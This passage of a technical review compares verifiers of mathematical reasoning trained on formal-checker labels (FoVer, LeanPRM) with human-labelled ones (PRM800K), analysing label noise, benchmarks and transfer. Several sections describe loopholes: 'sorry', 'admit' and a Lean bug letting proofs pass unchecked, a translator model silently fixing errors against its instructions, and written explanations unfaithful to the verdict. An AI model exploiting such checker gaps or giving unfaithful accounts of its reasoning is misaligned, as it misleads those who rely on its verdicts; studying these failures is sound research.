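| Fully correct proof marked as containing an error | 11 of 56 | 20% |

Translation failed about ten times as often on incorrect steps as on correct ones. The most common cause, with 12 cases, was that the translator silently corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Such a product can't be written in Lean, so the translator kept revising its code until it compiled, which removed the mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, including mistakes.

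Guo and colleagues found only one incorrect step that the system accepted after a faithful translation. The system mistook that step for a restatement of a known fact, which it does not check. This count leaves out the 22 incorrect steps with unfaithful translations. A developer who used the system to label training data would have no way to exclude those steps, and if the translation repaired a mistake, the step would probably be labelled "correct". The system could then miss as many as 23 of 117 errors, or 20%, instead of about 1%.

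False alarms had two main causes. Some steps belonged to an unusual proof strategy for which the system's library had no suitable helper lemmas. In other steps, the student had not said what kind of object a symbol stood for. For example, when a student factorises a matrix into *U*, Σ and *V*, a human reader knows that these are matrices too, but the translator could treat them as real numbers.

The students' proofs had about 8.5 steps on average, so with a 4% error rate per step, about 29% of correct proofs would contain at least one false alarm if errors were independent. The observed figure of 20% is lower, presumably because the errors cluster in certain proofs.

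### Errors from checking steps separately

FoVer tests each step while assuming the others are true, so a false step can make later steps too easy to prove. Suppose the second step of Betty's proof gave her savings as 40, when the theorem's assumptions imply 50. Isabelle assumes the second step when it tests the third, and if its simplifier combines that step with the theorem's assumptions, it gets 40 = 50. From that contradiction it can prove anything, including that the grandparents gave $1,000. The first-error convention avoids this problem.

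An undischarged assumption is a temporary assumption that a proof never removes. Kamoi and colleagues give an example in which A must be proved from three facts, B, B → C and C → A. A solution correctly derives C, then adds the line "assume A" and concludes that A is proved. Each line follows from the lines it uses, so checking them separately finds no error, even though the solution has assumed its conclusion. Kamoi and colleagues left such exercises out of FoVer's data. They suggest also checking the whole solution, which would expose the mistake, and labelling its final step "incorrect".

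Lean also accepts placeholders. It has a "sorry" keyword like Isabelle's, and a line that uses it triggers only a warning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not filter the original Lean proofs for "sorry", its equivalent "admit", or `native_decide`, a command that proves a claim by running compiled code. At least one of the three appears in 605 of the 10,634 proofs. A text search found only one training proof with the label "correct" and an explicit "sorry", so the direct effect on the labels is tiny. The researchers did not check whether other proofs rely on placeholders indirectly.

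`native_decide` is a legitimate command, but it requires trusting Lean's whole compiler, not just its small proof-checking core. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. They also describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that made a search command appear to succeed without a checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. LeanPRM used a later version of Lean.

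### Labels that are too strict

A checker's verdict is sometimes formally correct but stricter than a reasonable reader's. Kamoi and colleagues found an example in a verifier trained on FoVer's data. The problem asks for the whole number *x* with 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9. The solution multiplies through by 315 to get 189 < 45*x* < 245, then divides by 45 and rounds the upper bound, writing 4.2 < *x* < 5.44.

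The last step rounds the upper limit, which is exactly 5.444…, but the answer is still 5. The untrained model scored this step 1.00, while the trained verifier scored it 0.68 after giving the previous step 0.98. A score of 0.68 is not a rejection, but if a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step, this correct solution would rank below a wrong one whose lowest step scored 0.70.

LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that the proof does not justify, even if the step is true, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted how often a verifier flagged a step earlier than ProcessBench does. At three successive points in a long training run, the count rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. One would expect this increase if the verifier were learning LeanPRM's stricter standard, but the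 training data changed between the first two points, and nobody has checked whether the early flags fall on true but unjustified steps.

### Random and systematic noise

How much these errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call errors random if all correct responses are equally likely to be mislabelled, and likewise all incorrect ones. Errors are systematic if their likelihood depends on a feature of the response other than correctness, such as its format.

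Suppose that labels are wrong at random. A sound step gets the label "incorrect" with probability β, and a faulty step gets the label "correct" with probability α. A verifier that can tell sound steps from faulty ones, trained on many such labels with the cross-entropy loss, learns to give sound steps a score of 1 − β and faulty ones a score of α. The difference between the two scores is

*J* = (1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β.

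Gupta and Joshi derive the same factor for noisy rewards in reinforcement learning. With β = 0.25 and α = 0.05, *J* is 0.7. Sound steps score 0.75 and faulty ones score 0.05, so every sound step still ranks above every faulty one. The main drawback is that the verifier needs roughly 1/*J*² times as much data, or about twice as much, to learn the difference equally well. The labels carry no information only when α + β reaches 1.

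In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sound steps, 100 contain a harmless rounding and 100 are wrongly labelled "incorrect". The table shows the scores a verifier would learn if those false alarms were random, and if they fell on exactly the rounded steps. In both cases, every faulty step has the right label.

| | Random false alarms | False alarms on rounded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step without rounding | 0.9 | 1 |
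| Sound step with rounding | 0.9 | 0 |
| Faulty step | 0 | 0 |

The error rate is 10% in both columns. In the first, the verifier scores all sound steps slightly lower but still ranks them above the faulty ones. In the second, it learns to treat rounding as a mistake, so it gives a correct solution with one rounded number the same score as a wrong solution. More data labelled the same way would only strengthen that rule.

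The sampling noise in roll-out labels is mostly random, and extra continuations reduce it, but roll-outs also tend systematically to give low scores to sound steps in hard problems. Most errors that checkers introduce are systematic too, since a checker that truncates subtraction or rejects rounded numbers does so every time. Removing whole error classes, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did, makes sense when the errors are concentrated in those classes, but it doesn't correct patterns of error within the classes that remain. If sound steps fail in Lean mainly when they use an unusual strategy, as some did in *LeanSide*, a verifier trained on the labels will learn to give low scores to unusual proofs.

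## Does training on formal labels help with informal reasoning?

Training on FoVer's formal labels makes small language models clearly better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones in ordinary mathematical prose. The gains are smaller and less consistent when the models choose among finished solutions. It is still unclear whether the models learn to find errors or only to report judgements they could already make.

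Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 40,000 labelled steps and compared each with its original version, scoring both in the same way. The original models received a description of the task but no worked examples.

The first test used ProcessBench, and the second used best-of-7 selection on twelve benchmarks. Four cover mathematics (GSM8K, MATH, AQuA-RAT and AIME) and two cover logic (FOLIO and LogicNLI). The other six, which Kamoi and colleagues call unseen tasks, are further from the training data.

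### Ranking steps

The ProcessBench results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*r*₊ > *r*₋) + ½ P(*r*₊ = *r*₋),

where *r*₊ is the score of the correct step and *r*₋ that of the incorrect step. Suppose three correct steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83 on a scale of 100. Random scores give 50.

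Training raised the Llama model's AUROC from 67.4 to 77.3 and the Qwen model's from 75.9 to 85.8. Ignoring ties, the Qwen model puts about 14% of pairs in the wrong order, down from 24%. These gains are large given that the training data contained only logical formulas and Isabelle proofs.

### Choosing among seven solutions

In the best-of-7 tests, the mathematics scores rose by only one to two points on average. The table shows the percentage of problems in the unseen tasks for which the selected solution had the right answer.

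| Benchmark | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (does one text follow from another?) | 26.4 | 30.0 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| HANS (the same, with misleading wording) | 69.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro-NoMath (exam questions) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Temporal sequences | 90.4 | 97.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.0 | 96.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
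| Word sorting | 41.6 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of the six | 62.4 | 67.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The Llama model's gains on HANS and the last three tasks are statistically significant, but none of the Qwen model's gains in this table are. The evidence for broad transfer therefore comes mostly from the Llama model.

The Llama verifier scored lower than its untrained version on MATH and MMLU-Pro-NoMath, and the Qwen verifier scored lower than its untrained version on FOLIO, AIME and ANLI. Strictness about rounding may have contributed to the Llama verifier's drop on MATH. But the samples are small. With 250 problems per benchmark, as in the first version of the paper, the two-point drop on MMLU-Pro-NoMath amounts to five problems. Chance could explain a drop of that size, and could also explain most of the Qwen verifier's gains.

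A ten-point gain in AUROC can easily shrink to one or two points in best-of-7, because the verifier's choice often makes no difference. Suppose all seven solutions are right on 70% of problems and all wrong on 10%. Only the remaining 20% depend on the verifier. If it chooses correctly 10 percentage points more often on these problems, the overall score rises by two points. AUROC also compares steps from different problems, whereas best-of-7 compares solutions to the same problem, so a change that raises one score may not raise the other.

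The untrained models also had a slight disadvantage, because informal problems helped decide which trained model to keep, even though the training labels were formal. Kamoi and colleagues tried four learning rates and kept the one with the best average best-of-K score on three ordinary-language validation tasks. Two of these tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, which also supplies the last three tasks in the table.

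### Smaller and different training sets

Kamoi and colleagues trained the Llama model on each half of the data separately and tested it on five benchmarks to find out which part mattered.

| Training data | GSM8K | LogicNLI | HANS | Temporal | Tracking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Logic only | 86.8 | 46.0 | 75.2 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
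| Proofs only | 90.4 | 44.0 | 76.8 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 80.4 |
| Both | 88.4 | 41.2 | 81.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 80.8 |

Training on logic exercises alone or proofs alone produces most of the gain. Logic training gives the best result on LogicNLI and proof training gives the best on GSM8K, while the mixture does best on the three unseen tasks. Kamoi and colleagues therefore suggest that a verifier meant for one domain be trained only on that domain when suitable data exist. The mixture beats proofs alone by only 0.4 points on average, too little to show that adding logic exercises helps.

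The amount of data mattered little. Training on a random 10,000 steps, or about 310 updates, gave results comparable to training on all 40,000.

Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model, gained less, with its average over the same five benchmarks rising from 86.5 to 87.2. LogicNLI rose from 66.4 to 70.0 and temporal sequences from 87.6 to 89.2, two scores did not change, and GSM8K fell from 93.2 to 91.6. Kamoi and colleagues present this as evidence that mistakes made by weaker models can help train a verifier built on a stronger one. A gain of 0.7 points is weak support for that, although a model that starts at 86.5 has less room to improve.

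### Why formal training might transfer

Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the verifier's output format, since it outputs one of the same two words whether it reads a formula or a paragraph. They contrast this with work by Terufumi Morishita and colleagues, who trained language models to write formal logical derivations. Simple training on these derivations transferred poorly, so Morishita's group had to translate them into ordinary language and use a training method that limits forgetting. A verifier never has to write formulas, so training on them changes its behaviour less.

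This is a good explanation of why formal training does little harm, but it doesn't explain why the training helps. A model could give the same two answers everywhere and still learn nothing about prose from Isabelle proofs. For the training to help, judging a formal step and judging a sentence must require a common skill, such as checking whether a conclusion uses only what earlier steps established.

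A problem from the temporal sequences task may be an example of formal training helping with informal reasoning. The problem is to work out when Sarah could have gone to an art show, and a witness saw her at the office from 11am to 2pm. Step 7 of the solution nevertheless gives 11am to 2pm as the only time that fits. Llama 3.1 8B scores this step 0.94 before training and 0.06 after. Training on formal steps may have taught the model to compare a conclusion with its premises. But the model may already have been able to spot this contradiction, and its score before training may have been a poor measure of that ability.

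The rival explanation, that fine-tuning mainly calibrates a model that could already tell correct steps from faulty ones, cannot in its simplest form account for the ten-point AUROC gains. Shifting or stretching all scores by the same rule can make a fixed threshold work better, but it leaves the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. For example, a model that scores every correct step 0.99 and every faulty step 0.95 approves everything at a threshold of 0.5, yet its AUROC is already perfect because every correct step scores higher than every faulty one.

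Calibration can raise AUROC if the scores are biased by different amounts at different steps. The test format might cause such a bias, because it puts the word "correct" after every earlier step as a dummy reply. An untrained model may tend to continue this pattern, and the tendency may grow as the pattern gets longer. Suppose the model gives an early correct step 0.90, a late correct step 0.99 and a late faulty step 0.95. The faulty step then outranks the early correct one, and the AUROC is 50. Lowering both late scores by 0.09 raises it to 100, although the model has learned nothing new about errors. FoVer's training could have this effect, because its examples balance the two labels on the last step, which discourages repeating "correct".

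The ablations fit this explanation fairly well. Logic exercises and arithmetic proofs have little subject matter in common, yet training on either one raises the temporal sequences score to about 96, and a quarter of the data is enough. One would expect this if the model were mostly learning how to answer, but also if it were learning a simple, general habit of checking premises, so the ablations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

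A shuffled-label control would help to separate them. Researchers would keep the same 40,000 steps, format and balance of labels, but assign the labels to steps at random. If the AUROC still rose by most of the ten points, the checkers' verdicts would not be the cause. If it did not rise, the verdicts would matter, but perhaps only because they taught the model which of its existing judgements to report. A second control could test this by using true labels on formal steps so easy that the untrained model already judges them correctly. If those steps produced an equal gain, the harder ones would have taught no new skill. Kamoi and colleagues report neither control. The problem isn't unique to FoVer, since part of the gain that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found for their smallest model came from learning to write labels in a readable format.

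### Planning data as a second test

Pisano and Navigli's planning experiments avoid some of this difficulty, because their comparison models had also been trained as verifiers, but only on mathematical steps. Besides ProcessBench, they used MR-Ben, which tests whether a verifier can find the first error in solutions from several subjects. The table gives the average F1 across five subjects outside mathematics (biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic).

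| Model and original training data | Without planning data | With planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing PRM | 28.2 | 31.8 |

F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold a verifier uses to separate correct from incorrect, so some of these gains may come from greater strictness. On ProcessBench's Omni-MATH problems, for example, the Math-Shepherd model found the first error in only 4.0% of faulty solutions and approved 96.7% of sound ones. With planning data, it found the first error in 13.6% of faulty solutions but approved only 79.7% of sound ones. F1 tripled, from 7.6 to 23.2, largely because the model stopped approving nearly everything.

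The GSM8K results for the Qwen model trained on PRM800K are better evidence of learning. Planning data raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 67.6% on faulty solutions and from 89.6% to 90.2% on sound ones. A change in strictness alone is unlikely to raise both. But on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the same model found slightly more errors and approved fewer sound solutions.

Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples to see what had changed. The verifiers trained with planning data were better at catching mistakes in how a solution set up the problem, such as an invalid assumption or a constraint that was not in the question. They suggest that this is because every action in a planning problem has explicit preconditions, and the model has to judge whether they hold. This explanation is more specific than a shared output format, and researchers could test it by removing the illegal actions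 from the training data. However, the planning steps were already English sentences, so the training data was closer to informal reasoning than FoVer's was.

### A theoretical bound

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, offer a mathematical guarantee for FoVer's transfer, but it is almost uninformative in this case. Their theorem bounds the expected error on new tasks by the sum of the error on the training data and several other terms, including the checker's error rate and the distance *D* between training and test text. *D* is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of texts. Nearly all of FoVer's training steps are in formal notation and almost no ordinary prose is, so *D* is close to its maximum of 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is below a number close to or above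 1, which is true of any verifier. The companion result on how much data is enough requires a target error larger than *D*, so it doesn't help either. Rahman and Alsharari report bounds about twice the measured error, but they consider distances of only 0.05 to 0.30. Their bound of 0.252 for *D* = 0.30 is also lower than the theorem allows, because *D* is one of the terms in the sum.

### Do written explanations show how a model decided?

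A reader might take a verifier's written reasoning, such as that of LeanPRM's verifier, as an account of how the model reached its verdict. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tested the related assumption that an explanation will be right if the model's internal state while processing it contains a checker's verdict.

They trained small language models on text that contained a problem, an explanation and a short claim, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the checker's verdict from the model's internal activations over the explanation. The training loss was

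*L* = *L*_text + λ₁ *L*_claim + λ₂ *L*_verdict,

where *L*_text rewards predicting the next word, *L*_claim rewards the right claim, and *L*_verdict rewards activations from which the classifier can read the verdict.

In the Lean experiment, the classifier was right every time. Ananthula and Kumarappan then paired correct proofs with unfavourable explanations and faulty proofs with favourable ones. The classifier's verdict matched the explanation in 100% of cases and the proof in 1%. The explanations came from a small stock of prepared phrases, so the classifier may only have had to recognise whether a phrase was favourable. Its perfect score shows that the explanations contained the verdict, but doesn't show that the classifier checked the proofs.

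The mismatch was clearer in the experiment on computer code. The classifier recovered the checked facts about a program with 98.6% average accuracy. For a sorting program, the model also wrote the correct structured claims, including that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its prose described a program that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Across the reviewed examples, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

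Much of this failure came from the experiment's design. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that did not match the code, so it learned to write unrelated prose. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The experiment does show that the extra loss could not correct the prose. Raising its weight from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because *L*_verdict acts on the activations and does not train the model to choose different words.

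Training the LeanPRM verifier affects the reasoning it writes, but the reward doesn't check that reasoning, so a response with a bad argument and the right labels gets the full reward. Researchers could test whether the reasoning determines the labels by altering it, for example by inserting a false objection to a sound step, and seeing whether the labels change.

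## How do checker-labelled verifiers compare with human-labelled ones?

Verifiers trained on Lean's labels judge olympiad-style proofs better than verifiers trained on human labels, but do worse on shorter solutions that end in an answer. The training texts also differ in every such comparison, so none shows whether models learn more from a checker's labels than from a person's.

### How people labelled PRM800K

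The human labels in these comparisons come from PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. Under their labelling instructions, a step is negative if it is inappropriate in context, unreasonable, incorrect or not easy to verify. Any other step is positive if it makes progress towards the solution and neutral if it doesn't. Z3 and Lean do not distinguish positive steps from neutral ones.

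The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Lightman and colleagues removed the quality-control items and the steps annotators could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, annotators compared several continuations at each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and the labels were repetitive. In the main phase, annotators read finished solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled negative.

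Lightman and colleagues wanted mistakes that would fool a verifier, so they sampled many solutions to each problem and showed annotators the wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM scored highest. They did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reach the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps are correct because annotators also labelled the sound steps before each mistake.

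Lightman and colleagues would have needed several more large human-labelled datasets to measure how much it helps to select convincing wrong solutions for labelling. They instead trained smaller models on labels from their largest PRM. In this simulation, selecting convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as sampling at random. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as they had done when collecting human labels, made the simulated training unstable and brought no gain.

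The PRM trained on these labels also worked outside mathematics. When choosing among 100 solutions to each question, it was right on 80.0% of 60 chemistry questions, compared with 68.9% for the outcome reward model and 71.7% for the most common answer. In physics the figures were 86.7%, 77.8% and 82.2% on 45 questions. The PRM beat the most common answer by only five questions in chemistry and two in physics, so this is weak evidence of transfer, though it is consistent with FoVer's results.

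Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on human labels from PRM800K and on labels from Monte Carlo roll-outs. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a verifier locates errors, the human-labelled verifier had an F1 of 56.5, against 40.2 for the one trained on hard roll-out labels, although the roll-out dataset was larger. The roll-out verifier did better on grade-school problems (77.0 against 68.2) but far worse on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH (20.2 against 44.3). The human-labelled verifier had no advantage when choosing among eight solutions. It was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the roll-out verifier and 66.2% for taking the most common answer.

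### How reliable are the human labels?

Before joining the main phase of PRM800K, annotators had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. This was an undemanding entry requirement, and it doesn't measure the annotators' error rate. Lightman and colleagues also slipped 10 to 20 test problems into each round and removed annotators whose work got worse. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports wrong labels in the released dataset and refers to a comment on the dataset's public issue tracker.

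*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how much experts agree, because several judged each solution. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise were asked to name the first wrong step, if there was one. When they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth annotator joined. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same answer, and discarded about 30%. The table covers the solutions they kept.

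| Source of problems | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Right answers reached through a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Annotators must have agreed even less often before the discards. They agreed less on faulty solutions than on sound ones, partly because they had to name the same step in a faulty solution but only had to find nothing wrong in a sound one. Some disagreements are mistakes, and others come from careful readers who differ over whether a gap in the argument matters. A training set that records one verdict per step doesn't show either kind of disagreement.

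Even people with this training hesitated over olympiad problems they did not know how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which PRM800K's annotators did not have. Zheng and colleagues also dropped a few solutions (under 1%) in which the annotators found no error although the final answer was wrong. Most were solutions to olympiad problems, where missing an error is most understandable.

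As the last column shows, more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with the right answer contain a faulty step. Outcome labels would mark these faulty solutions "correct".

Labelling harder work carefully takes experts a long time. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, all written by three leading models of 2025. This took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, labelling LeanPRM's 152,005 steps by hand would take one person about 40,000 hours, or roughly twenty years of full-time work. LeanPRM's proofs may be quicker to check than olympiad solutions, but labelling them by hand would still be too much work for most research groups.

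### LeanPRM against PRM800K

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same reinforcement-learning recipe for 500 updates each. They trained one on their Lean-labelled proofs and the other on PRM800K, converted to the same format. They tested both on five benchmarks and, for reference, gave the same instructions to four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

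Two of the benchmarks use balanced accuracy. If a verifier accepts a share *t* of the correct proofs and a share *f* of the faulty ones, then

balanced accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

A verifier that accepts everything has *t* = *f* = 1 and scores 50%, however many of the proofs are correct.

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | PRM800K labels | LeanPRM labels | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
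| LeanPRM-Bench: proofs with every step labelled right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| PRMBench: first error found | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy on whole proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| ProcessBench: F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

The LeanPRM verifier beat the human-labelled one on four benchmarks but scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. On ProcessBench, training on Lean's labels barely changed the untrained model's score, while training on human labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score into the range of commercial models.

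Each figure is the mean of three runs of the same trained model, so the spread between runs measures sampling variation but not how much a second training run would have differed. The 14.4-point gap on LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs is about three standard errors, and the 9.7-point gap on Hard2Verify's 200 solutions is about two.

The LeanPRM verifier's win on PRMBench is the hardest to explain away. According to Pandit and colleagues, the benchmark was made from correct PRM800K solutions into which a language model inserted errors, so the PRM800K verifier should have done better there if familiarity with the text were the main factor. The lead is only 4.1 points, but the commercial models are hardly ahead of the LeanPRM verifier, so the benchmark may leave little room for scores above 48.

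The untrained model's score of 37.1 on Hard2Verify is not a reliable measure of its ability. A verifier that accepted everything would score 50, and the model most likely fell below that because the scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't parse it. In their own test, Pandit and colleagues scored the larger Qwen3-8B at 77.6 with no special training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored the same model at 52.4 before training and 66.7 after.

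So an untrained model in one set-up beat the trained model in the other by 11 points. The set-ups use different prompts and may also allow different amounts of reasoning. Pandit and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per response, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their models with a limit of 6,656. More reasoning helps on this benchmark, where raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Some of the gain over the untrained model therefore probably comes from practice at giving a readable answer within a token limit. Both trained verifiers had that practice, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the untrained model.

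### Choosing among sixteen proofs

IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues drew 16 proofs of a problem and picked one at random from those the verifier accepted. The pick was fully correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM verifier, 33.2% with the PRM800K verifier, and 32.4% without a verifier.

The PRM800K verifier was close to chance because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only about 30% were correct. Combined with its balanced accuracy of 57.0%, these figures imply that it accepted roughly 89% of the correct proofs and 75% of the faulty ones. Most solutions in PRM800K contain a mistake, so the balance of the verifier's training data is a less likely cause of this leniency than a failure to recognise the errors in olympiad proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers in general mark nearly every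 step of such proofs as correct.

The LeanPRM verifier's advantage over chance is 3.5 points, which is less than one would expect from its balanced accuracy. A score of 66.4% means that *t* − *f* = 0.328. If 30% of the proofs are correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

0.3*t* / (0.3*t* + 0.7*f*),

and this can't be lower than 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.672), or about 39%. That is at least 9 points better than taking proofs at random from the whole benchmark. Within a single problem, most of the advantage is gone. The verifier probably owes part of its score to telling problems that models usually prove from problems that they usually fail, and this doesn't help when all 16 candidates attempt the same problem. When it rejects all 16, the choice is also random.

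### Model size and the commercial models

On three of the five benchmarks, training on LeanPRM improved scores at all three sizes that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Parameters | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.7 → 54.0 | 3.6 → 61.8 | 48.4 → 58.4 | 3.2 → 34.9 |
| 4 billion | 48.2 → 74.7 | 37.1 → 72.8 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 74.3 → 74.9 |
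| 8 billion | 45.7 → 75.0 | 52.4 → 66.7 | 58.4 → 67.2 | 79.5 → 79.3 |

The smallest model's gains are inflated, since before training it produced readable labels for fewer than one proof in five on Hard2Verify and ProcessBench. The largest model was no better than the middle one on proofs. On Hard2Verify it was worse, partly because 9% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 2% for the middle model. On readable answers alone, the two scored about the same, at 74.7 and 75.1. Only the 4-billion-parameter model was used to compare Lean's labels with human ones, so it is not known how the advantage of Lean's labels changes with model size.

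On LeanPRM-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter verifier beat Claude Sonnet 5 and came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed the commercial models by 8 to 13 points on Hard2Verify and by 14 to 19 on IMO-GradingBench, so it does not judge proofs as well as they do in general. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline and the same Claude models as the training data, and the verifier has learned that pipeline's conventions. A model that wasn't trained on this data has no strong reason to guess those conventions from a prompt, especially the rule about the last step of an unfinished proof.

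All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. A LeanPRM verifier trained for longer labelled 29.5% of these exactly, compared with 11.5% for the PRM800K verifier. The difference comes partly from skill and partly from labelling conventions, and a few of the labels may be wrong, such as the one for the proof about 1,985 numbers. The longer training, which also used earlier versions of the data, raised the verifier's scores to 79.0 on Hard2Verify and 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench but lowered its ProcessBench score to 72.6.

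### Other explanations for LeanPRM's lead

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested whether general practice in mathematics could explain the difference. They trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for the right final answer. Its score on solving problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it got no better at judging proofs, which rules out that explanation.

The kind of text is harder to rule out as an explanation. LeanPRM consists of proofs, and PRM800K of solutions to problems with a final answer. The test sets divide the same way. LeanPRM-Bench and IMO-GradingBench consist of proofs, and by Pandit and colleagues' count, 78.5% of Hard2Verify is open-ended, compared with 10.3% of ProcessBench. Except on PRMBench, each verifier beat the other on the test sets that most resembled its own training data. The same pattern would appear if the two sets of labels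 were equally good.

The mistakes also come from different generations of models. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while much newer Claude models wrote LeanPRM's proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that verifiers catch a weaker model's errors more easily than a stronger one's. Training on LeanPRM's errors should therefore prepare a verifier better than training on PRM800K's for Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human labels on the same proofs might have been just as useful, though much more expensive.

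Overlap between training and test problems may favour the human labels on ProcessBench. Lightman and colleagues put 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems from MATH into PRM800K's training set, and one of ProcessBench's four parts draws on the MATH test problems. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own verifier on PRM800K, they removed every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe no such step, so their PRM800K verifier may have trained on other solutions to some ProcessBench problems. This could explain only part of its 8-point lead, which is averaged over all four parts.

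The two verifiers received the same number of updates but used their data unequally. Both processed 32,000 examples, which is 3.12 passes over LeanPRM's training proofs and 0.45 of a pass over PRM800K, so more than half of the human-labelled solutions went unused. More updates would probably not have closed the gap, though, because the PRM800K verifier hardly ever saw the same solution twice and its score on held-out PRM800K data changed little over the second half of training. The repetition in LeanPRM is very uneven. Because of the balancing within each source, the few hundred faulty proofs from Lean-Workbook must have come up around 30 times each. This makes memorising more likely, which would hurt the LeanPRM verifier on new proofs.

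The benchmarks also differ in what they count as an error. Hard2Verify's experts gave no credit for inadequately supported claims or for steps that build on an earlier mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored IMO-GradingBench so that only fully correct proofs count as correct. Both standards are close to the one used in LeanPRM's labels. ProcessBench is more lenient about missing justifications. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this explains most of their loss on that benchmark, but they have not tested it.

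Greater strictness alone could also produce part of the gain on the other two. A verifier that accepts 75% of faulty proofs can improve its balanced accuracy by becoming stricter, if the additional proofs it rejects are more often faulty than correct. The verifiers give only yes-or-no verdicts, so one can't test this by moving a threshold on the PRM800K verifier and measuring how much of the gap closes.

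The comparison lacks a verifier trained on the same proofs with labels from another source. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have a language model judge label their proofs, so they can't separate the effect of Lean's labels from the effect of training on proofs. Until someone trains such a verifier, their result supports LeanPRM as a whole, with its modern proofs, strict labels and no annotators, over an older human-labelled dataset of a different kind.

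### FoVer against PRM800K

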